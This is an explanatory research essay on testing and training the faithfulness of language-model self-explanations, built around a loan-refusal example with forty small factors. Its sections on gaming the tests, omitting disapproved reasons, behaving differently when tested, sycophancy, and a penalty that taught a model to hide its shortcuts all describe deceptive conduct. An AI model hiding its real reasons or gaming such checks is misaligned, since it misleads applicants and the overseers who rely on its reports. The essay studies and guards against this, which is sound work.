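| Brief | 40% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Full | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The full explanation wins when changes are common and loses when they are rare, although the model explains itself equally well in both cases.

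F-AUROC avoids this problem. The tester asks for explanations of five lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each. The score is the area under the outline that encloses these points and the two corners for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything. It runs from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones. The two kinds of explanation in the table give a score of 0.83, however rare the changes are.

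A high F-AUROC means that the model's short explanations pick out words that mattered, and its longer ones add more such words and few irrelevant ones. A model that has fifty words to explain a decision based on forty facts needs a similar ability.

Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC, and every score rose with accuracy on the underlying questions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trend for a different task, in which models edit a text to reverse their own prediction. On that task, the correlation between model size and success was 0.87.

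Siegel and colleagues caution that when a common-sense question has one natural solution, a capable model can name the right reason just by writing what a person would write, without reporting anything about itself. That shortcut is less likely to work for a loan file with forty facts of equal weight, where no single reason stands out.

### Why single edits fail on spread decisions

Removing one of the thirty facts against the first applicant lowers the model's probability by 0.73 percentage points, and removing one of the ten facts in favour raises it by 0.63. Neither removal changes the advice, so the CT divides zero by zero and F-AUROC has no hit rate to plot. The phi-CCT is also undefined, because a correlation needs both quantities to vary and the advice never does.

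The CCT uses the size of each shift, which gives it slightly more information. The thirty facts against the applicant all produce the same shift, so the correlation among them is undefined. Across all forty facts, the only variation is between 0.73 and 0.63, so the score depends entirely on which side's facts the explanation mentions. An explanation that names A, B and C scores 0.16. One that names all thirty facts against the applicant and none of the ten in favour gets a perfect score of 1. Naming all forty, which is the complete answer, makes the correlation undefined again.

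Researchers normally pool thousands of cases, and some loan files will be close enough for one fact to reverse the advice. Pooling therefore produces a score, but the phi-CCT still measures how close each decision was, when it should measure how much each fact weighed. In a file with log-odds of 0.1, removing any fact with a weight of 0.15 against the applicant reverses the advice, so a good explanation would have to mention every such fact. In the first applicant's file, a fact with the same weight counts as irrelevant, and the test penalises the model for mentioning it.

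Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect redundant reasons either. Requiring larger effects makes this problem worse. Karvonen and colleagues, for instance, count an edit as important only if it changes the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no single fact in the first file has an effect close to that size.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

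Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model does on changed inputs, a property called *simulatability*. This test doesn't require particular words, so a sentence like "many small things counted against this application" can get credit if it improves the observer's predictions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models read short descriptions and made a binary decision about each, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave soon, then explained it. The researchers then chose a second, similar case. In six of the seven datasets, this was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. The seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

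Five language models, including four of the 18, served as predictors. Each saw the original case, the model's answer and the second case, and predicted the model's answer to the second case. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

The normalised version is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation produces. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or about 35%.

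Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped. The gains ranged from 3.8 points for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 10.8 for Gemma 3 4B. The effect of model size was less clear than in Siegel and colleagues' tests. Larger Qwen 3 models had higher normalised gains, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

Much of the gain doesn't depend on special self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and the substitutes still produced roughly nine-tenths of the normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions.

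Explanations also made the predictors less likely to expect a change when the model's answer stayed the same. The predictors made this mistake in 17–39% of such cases without an explanation and in 12–20% with one. A vague but reassuring explanation might also achieve some of this reduction. The two strongest predictors, which made the mistake less often, gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11–12 for the other three.

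An average gain can also hide serious failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car with failed brakes continue straight, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved, the model chose to swerve.

The predictors were language models, and people may benefit less from explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The change in accuracy ranged from −2 to +6 points, depending on how the researchers had written the follow-up questions. A language model doing the same task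 agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%.

The evidence an explanation names also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) built explanations from the parts of a passage that had most influenced a model's answer. Quoting the most influential sentence improved a language model's predictions by 13.8 points on average, and quoting the top three by 16.9. Quoting single words made almost no difference. Rewriting the evidence in more fluent prose gave only about two points, so an explanation that reads well may still be of little use for prediction.

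Simulatability suits decisions that rest on many weak factors better than word-matching does, but Mayne and colleagues' measure of it would not work on the first loan file. Changing two of the forty facts never changes the advice, so a predictor who always says "same again" is right every time, and the explanation cannot improve the predictions. Allowing a few more changes would not be enough, because the normalised gain shrank as the researchers raised the limit from one changed feature to five.

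Their scoring also doesn't account for explanations that admit doubt. GPT-5.2 once described its choice as arbitrary, and the researchers note that checking this would require asking it the same question repeatedly. The scoring problem would affect any loan file with a probability near 50%.

### A proposed test with group edits

The test proposed below combines parts of the published tests. The tester edits groups of facts, and the reader gives a probability instead of a yes or no.

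1. The model gives its advice, its probability and an explanation.
2. The auditor makes several edited files. One lacks exactly the facts that the explanation names. Others lack groups of different sizes that it doesn't name. All copies of a fact go together.
3. The auditor runs the model on each edited file in a fresh session and records its probability.
4. A reader who has seen the original file, the advice and the explanation predicts each of those probabilities. Another reader does the same without the explanation.
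5. The auditor squares the error of each prediction and averages the squares. The explanation's score is the amount by which it lowers this average.

Suppose a model explains, "I advise declining because of A, B and C", and gives a probability of 95.3%. A reader who takes the three reasons as the whole case expects the probability to fall to 50% without them, but it only falls to 92.8%. The table compares this reader with one who learned that thirty facts counted against the application and ten for it, all about equally. Both readers know that the model starts from an even chance. The second reader can therefore work out that the surplus of twenty facts produces log-odds of 3.0, or 0.15 per fact.

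| Facts removed | Model's probability | Reader told "A, B and C" | Reader told "thirty against ten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 92.8% | 50% | 92.8% |
| Ten others against the applicant | 81.8% | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| All 27 others against the applicant | 25.9% | 95.3% | 25.9% |

A reader who is told "A, B and C" has an average squared error of 0.23, compared with 0.17 for a reader who gets no explanation and assumes that no edit matters. The explanation therefore scores worse than no explanation, even though all three reasons are true.

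The auditor should first get rough estimates of the weights, then choose groups of facts whose removal gives a wide range of results. If every edit is small, a reader who always predicts 95% scores well, and so does any explanation that encourages that prediction. Choosing groups at random doesn't help much, because removing a random half of the facts would almost never reverse this refusal.

Leaving blanks in a file can make it unlike anything the model normally processes. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by using real records, but an archive will seldom contain records of two applicants who differ only in the ten facts an auditor wants to change. Filling the blanks with ordinary values is a workable compromise if the auditor tells the reader which values were used, because reversing a fact moves the total twice as far as removing it.

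The test also needs to be checked. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, then judges such measures by how often they score the faithful one higher. An auditor could start with a simpler case, such as a formula with forty known weights. If the test doesn't rank "thirty against ten" above "A, B and C" for that formula, it isn't ready to be used on a language model.

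### Mixing spread and concentrated decisions

A model could do well on the first file by telling every applicant that many small factors counted and none was decisive, but this would badly mislead the applicant with the bankruptcy.

A two-sided check, also a proposal, guards against this by mixing the two kinds of decision. The auditor collects, say, 100 spread and 100 concentrated decisions, using removal experiments to tell them apart and leaving out borderline cases. The model explains each one. A judge who doesn't know which kind it is records whether the explanation says that many factors contributed and none was decisive. The results might look like this:

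| | Says "many factors" | Names one or a few deciding facts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 spread decisions | 80 (right) | 20 (wrong) |
| 100 concentrated decisions | 10 (wrong) | 90 (right) |

The model gives "many factors" as its explanation for 80% of the spread decisions and 10% of the concentrated ones, so its score is the difference, 70 points. A model that always gives this explanation scores 100 − 100 = 0, and one that never gives it also scores 0. A stock answer therefore scores 0 on this test, even though it could do well in the hotel audit.

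Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for this difference. If nine out of ten refusals at a bank are concentrated, a model that never gives "many factors" as its explanation is right 90% of the time. The two error rates are also worth reporting separately because the errors harm people differently. Twenty applicants would try to fix a fact that can't change the result, and ten would not learn that correcting one entry could have reversed it.

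The two sets of files should have similar lengths and probabilities. Otherwise the model can pick the right kind of explanation from the look of the file. It might, for example, call a bankruptcy decisive whenever a file contains one. To catch this, the auditor can add a bankruptcy with a weight of 3.5 to the first applicant's file. This raises the log-odds from 3.0 to 6.5, but the model would decline the application at 3.0 too. An honest explanation would identify the bankruptcy as the largest factor and make clear that the bank would have refused without it.

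Testers should give the model each file several times, because self-explanations can be unstable, as Teofili and colleagues found in record matching. They should score every answer separately, because crediting the best of several attempts, as faithful@k does, would reward a model for varying its answers at random.

Teofili and colleagues also checked whether a model's list of important details agreed with the changes it predicted would reverse its decision. The same comparison is a quick first check on a loan explanation. If a model lists A, B and C as the deciding facts but also lists eleven facts that would have to change to reverse the decision, at least one of the lists is wrong, and the auditor can see this without editing anything.

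### How a model could game each test

This can happen without the model intending to deceive. If developers use a test as a training target, training will reinforce whatever raises the score.

| Test | A way to score well without honest explanations | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| CT | Repeat the whole input | Also penalise mentions of irrelevant words |
| CCT and phi-CCT | Mention only adjectives and adverbs, the only words these tests insert | Edit facts of every kind |
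| F-AUROC | List likely words in order of importance without explaining how they mattered | Have people read a sample |
| Simulatability | Say that similar cases would get the same answer | Include as many cases where the answer changes as where it doesn't |
| Group-edit test | Give a long table of weights that only a machine could use | Limit the length and use human readers |
| Two-sided check | Guess the kind of decision from cues in the file | Add cases where the cue is misleading |

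Some ways of gaming a test of honesty can be detected from the text of the explanations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward models for mentioning a factor only when it changed the answer. They point out that a model could learn to write less, to avoid mentioning the wrong thing, or to copy large parts of the prompt, so they track the length of the explanations and the share of their words that comes from the prompt.

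Siegel and colleagues warn that a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of its real reasons. Neither a good average score nor the group-edit test on a single loan file would reveal this, because an explanation that leaves out the applicant's postcode throws off each prediction by a few points at most. To find the omission, the auditor has to compare many pairs of files that differ only in the postcode and report that result separately.

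Mayne and colleagues found some reassuring evidence. In their income task, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make highly misleading explanations more likely, while changing education or occupation did. In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married and based this mainly on her managerial job. When the researchers changed her race to Black and her marital status to divorced, it predicted a low income, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. The models had no clear incentive to hide anything, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how their results would carry over to models that do.

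A model that recognises a test could also explain itself more carefully than it does in ordinary use. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs of this in more than 145,000 explanations and found only six clear cases. In four of them, Gemini 3 Pro recognised a well-known diabetes dataset. An auditor can reduce this risk by writing new loan files and mixing them with the real applications sent to the model.

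## Training a model to explain such decisions

An auditor who can measure how honest an explanation is can turn those measurements into training data. Several research groups have tried this, and their models learned to report more accurately what influenced them. But the experiments use either five attributes or single facts that change the answer, so they don't show whether training could produce an honest explanation of the first loan refusal.

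### Reporting weights that common sense can't supply

A model that says it weighs price heavily when choosing a condo may only be guessing what most buyers care about. To rule this out, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues gave models random preferences (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025). They invented 100 choosers, each making one kind of choice, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each chooser's options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

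The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser, without showing them the weights. They had the models make new choices and estimated the weights from those choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had largely learned the preferences. The researchers also asked the models how heavily each attribute counted, in separate conversations where the models couldn't look back at their own choices.

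| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the instilled weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices alone | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights that nobody instilled, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights that nobody instilled, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

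To train the models on correct reports, the researchers showed them the true weights of half the choosers, then tested them on the other half. The last two rows come from 100 new choosers, such as Jean Valjean picking a cereal, for whom the models relied on preferences they already had. These results are the most useful for a bank, whose model also got its weights from ordinary training. The trained models come close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their experiments with people choosing homes.

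Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on choices may also have taught the models how to describe themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise argues that an accurate report could be a stored fact about the model that it retrieves when asked. An applicant may not care where a correct report comes from, but a stored description can go out of date when later training changes the decisions, and it can be wrong about an unusual file.

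A decision based on five attributes is also very different from one based on forty weak factors. Five random weights of this kind have an effective number of about 4, as do the hiring scores, so a model can do well by getting one or two large weights right. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

No one appears to have published a version of this experiment with dozens of attributes. A follow-up from October 2026, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau's *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, again uses five. Its main finding is that accurate reports can appear much later in training than accurate choices. Partway through training, the choices of a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in the same training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83,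 although the model had not been trained to report. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose well but never reported accurately. A developer who stops training as soon as the decisions look right could end up with a model that explains them badly.

Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can describe its preferences only if it stores them early enough in the network for its existing language machinery to use them. When they trained only the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports improved markedly. They also compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. Such a comparison might one day help detect when a model is reciting a self-description, without anyone having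 to verify what the description says.

### Learning from edits that change the answer

With real decisions, nobody knows the true weights in advance. Karvonen and colleagues therefore built CHIVE, a system released in August 2026 that finds odd behaviour in a model and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of thousands of prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
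2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names caused this mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 answers with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

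The researchers turn the experiments into yes-or-no claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out those in between.

They first used these claims to test three tools that read a network's internal activity. One answers questions about the activity, another describes it in words, and a third breaks it into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted which claims were true, both with and without the tools. The tools did not improve its predictions for Gemma, where its AUC was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools often identified both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The written descriptions included that link for only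 3 of 479 true claims. For now, rerunning an edited loan file is a much better way to find out what mattered.

The researchers then trained two models to judge such claims about their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims based on Opus's investigations, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims based on investigations it had run on itself. On new investigations, both predicted the effects of edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation.

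The training also carried over to hint experiments, which it had not included. In one, users gave their opinion on who was wrong in a personal dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B always reported that the opinion had changed its answer. Afterwards, it reported this in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. On multiple-choice questions with planted hints, the figures were 83% and 53%. The larger model rarely reported an influence that was absent, but even after training it identified only 11% of the opinions and 45% of the planted hints that had changed its answer.

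Training the models to write explanations in their own words gave mixed results. When Qwen3-8B explained its verdicts on the personal disputes, it attributed them to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't. It had learned a stock answer that would score 2 points out of 100 on a two-sided check. The larger model did better, with 61% and 31%. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak readers predict the effects of edits but made strong readers' predictions worse, because the explanations included confident, specific claims about the edits, and those claims were often wrong.

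The training examples may have encouraged this. They were reports full of measured results, such as how often an error occurred after a parameter was renamed. A model that imitates such a report without running any experiments has to make up the results.

### Why these labels miss spread decisions

No single fact in the first loan file has a large effect, so CHIVE would label all forty claims about single facts false. A model trained on those labels would correctly learn that no single fact matters much, but not that removing 21 of the facts together reverses the advice.

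CHIVE also filters out claims with a vague mechanism. The paper's example is a claim that several elements of a story together make the model choose a particular character name, which is close to describing a spread decision. This filter alone removes between a third and two thirds of the claims. Two smaller filters drop edits that changed several things at once and results that another attempt couldn't reproduce. The thresholds and filters make sense for getting clean data, but they select for behaviour with one strong cause.

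However, when the researchers put the discarded claims back, the trained models beat Opus 4.8 by the widest margin on claims with a vague mechanism, where the larger model's AUC was 0.852, compared with 0.811 for Opus. Training may therefore help with diffuse causes too, although every true claim still needed an edit that shifted the behaviour by at least 50 points.

A method like the one in *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) would give the first applicant an absurd explanation. The researchers trained models to end each answer with a line saying which outside information they had relied on. To label an example, they removed the information and asked the question four more times. If the model gave the same answer at least three times, the correct line was "none". This worked well for its intended purpose of disclosing influences such as a user's suggestion or a search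 result. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, averaged over cases with and without a real influence, rose from 49% to 86%, where guessing gives 50%. When the researchers trained on shuffled labels, accuracy stayed at chance, so the model had learned more than the format.

If someone labelled the thirty facts against the first applicant this way, nearly every label would be "none", because the model still declines about 94.5% of the time when any one of them is removed. Each label would be correct for its own fact, but together they would teach the model to say that it refused the loan without relying on anything in the file.

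### Rewarding reasoning that helps a reader predict

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model for simulatability, which means that another model can read its reasoning trace and predict its answer to a changed question. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its trace until the prediction is correct, then trains on the new version.

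In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that their husband was saving, and adds that they think it wasn't. The model agrees, but without that remark it would have said that eating the donut was wrong. Before training, its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but not that the opinion had influenced the answer. After training, the model was still sycophantic, but a reader could see this because it argued that eating the donut was wrong and then said it would change its answer to match the user's view.

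Training raised the score for detecting the influence of planted hints like this one by about 35 points out of 100. For more general changes, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least", predictions improved by only about 2 points. This may be because a model can mention a planted hint in one sentence of its trace but has no equally simple way to describe everything else that shapes its answer. Explaining a decision based on forty small facts seems closer to the second, harder task.

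Some of that small gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. On two of the four sets of questions, predictions also improved for a reader who saw only the answers. A bank that carelessly trained a model with this reward could change which applicants get loans.

Training also improved detection less for hints against an answer. The detection score rose from 53 to 57 for these hints, compared with 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer. A loan file contains facts for and against approval, so a training set needs edits of both kinds.

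### Whether a model is its own best explainer

Training a model to explain itself makes most sense if it can learn something about itself that another model can't. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found evidence that it can. They trained models on three tasks: describing what kind of text activates an internal feature, predicting the effect of replacing part of the network's activity, and predicting the effect of removing a hint from the question.

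On the hint task, Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were exactly right 83.4% of the time after training, compared with 8.9% without it. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, was exactly right 58.1% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B also described its own features better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did, so greater capability didn't make up for the disadvantage of explaining a different model. A model's advantage in explaining itself was greatest when there was little training data.

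Karvonen and colleagues used the same two small models and found no such advantage. After training on the same examples, each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. The researchers suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it would need more data to appear on their more varied task.

If the advantage is real, a bank should train the model that makes the decisions to explain them. If it isn't, a separate model could write the explanations just as well, and the bank could improve that model without risk of changing its lending. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases, people should check a model's descriptions of itself against experiments either way.

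### What different rewards would teach

**Human approval.** A rater sees the loan file, the advice and the explanation, but not the weights. If two models refuse the same applicant for different reasons but give the same explanation, they get the same rating, even if the explanation is true of only one of them. Rewarding approval therefore favours explanations that sound right, whether or not they are true. Raters who like a clear main reason would teach the model to blame the employment history, while those who like modesty would teach it to say "many factors contributed" about every refusal, including the one that rested on a bankruptcy. People are still the best judges of whether an explanation is clear.

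One training method has the model list a weight for every fact and lose reward in proportion to the squared error from the measured weights. This ties the reward to what influenced the decision, but a model that can't detect how much each fact weighed in a particular file does best by reporting each fact's average weight across all files. Suppose a late payment has a weight of 0.30 when debts are high and 0 otherwise, and half the applicants have high debts. The model would report 0.15, which is wrong for every applicant. Rewarding correlation with the measured weights instead would be worse for the first loan file, whose true weights are all equal. Any differences between its measured weights are noise, so the model would earn its reward by matching noise. Even a perfect list of forty weights doesn't determine what a fifty-word explanation should say.

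**A reader's predictions on group edits.** Here the reward is how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions when groups of facts are removed from the file. The next table shows how much three kinds of explanation would lower the reader's average squared error. For the first loan file, it uses the three edits from the previous section. For the bankruptcy file, one edit removes the bankruptcy and another removes the five small facts in the applicant's favour. A reader told only that there were many small factors expects no change until nearly all the facts against the applicant are gone, and then expects an even chance. A reader given a short reason expects an even chance once the facts it names are removed.

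| What the model says | First loan file | Bankruptcy file | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate account of each decision | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Always "many small factors, none decisive" | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Always one to three main reasons | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

If the training set contained only spread decisions, the stock disclaimer would earn about 85% of the possible reward, so training would do little to produce anything better. If it contained only concentrated decisions, a short reason would score almost as well as the full truth. With an even mix, a model that always gives the disclaimer or always gives a short reason loses a significant share of the reward.

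This reward fits the problem best, but it depends on the reader. CHIVE's trained explanations helped weak readers and misled strong ones, so a developer who used only a weak reader could reward confident errors. The reward also needs a length limit, as does the test it comes from.

### A penalty that taught silence

A reward can also teach a model to hide its reasons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to the passage, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this happened in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model.

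During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

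The same could happen with the applicant's postcode. If raters mark down explanations that mention it, the model can improve its score by leaving it out of the explanation while still using it in the decision. A bank that doesn't want the model to use postcodes should train the model to decide without them. Raters should mark down an explanation for being wrong or misleading, but never for disclosing a factor the model used.

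It also seems safer to train the explanation that the applicant reads and leave the reasoning trace alone. Hase and Potts got good results by training traces to disclose more, but a mistake in the reward used for this training could damage the traces that developers rely on to spot problems. Better traces also don't guarantee better explanations. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, accuracy in the reasoning reached 74%, but accuracy in the statement it gave the user stayed at 50%, the same as guessing.

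### A proposed training recipe

The following is a proposal. It combines parts that researchers have tested separately, mostly on decisions with few factors.

1. Collect about 5,000 files covering several kinds of decision, such as loans, job applications and hotel choices. Include similar numbers of spread, concentrated and intermediate decisions, with between five and sixty facts each. Add some misleading cases, such as a bankruptcy that made no difference because the other facts were enough.
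2. Keep a frozen copy of the model and measure its weights on each file. With 200 runs per file, each missing a random half of the facts, this takes a million short runs. Then remove larger groups to find out what reverses the advice.
3. Turn the measurements into explanations of at most sixty words. A program supplies the facts, such as thirty against ten, and a language model puts them into varied, plain wording. If the measurements are too noisy to settle something, the explanation should say so. It shouldn't cite experiments, because the trained model won't have run any when it talks to an applicant.
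4. Train the model on these explanations without training on the advice or the reasoning trace. Add a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour on ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues tried such a penalty on 1% of their training samples, and the model's ordinary behaviour hardly changed.
5. Continue with a reward based on readers' predictions for new group edits, including edits to facts in the applicant's favour. Use several readers, at least one of them strong, and don't train them alongside the model. Keep the limit of sixty words.
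6. Measure the weights again after each round. If training has changed how the model decides, the old explanations describe a model that no longer exists.
7. Test the result on a kind of decision that was not in the training set, on files with more facts than any in it, and with human readers. Score spread and concentrated decisions separately.

The final test needs to compare the trained model with two others. The first is a copy trained on the same explanations, but with the explanations shuffled among the files. If this copy does as well, the training has taught only a style of explanation. The second is a different model trained to explain the lending model. If it does as well, the bank can use it without changing the lending model.

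If neither explainer passes the test on new kinds of decisions, the bank can run the experiments for each applicant who asks. The language model then only has to put the measured results into words, and a program can check that the model copied the numbers correctly.
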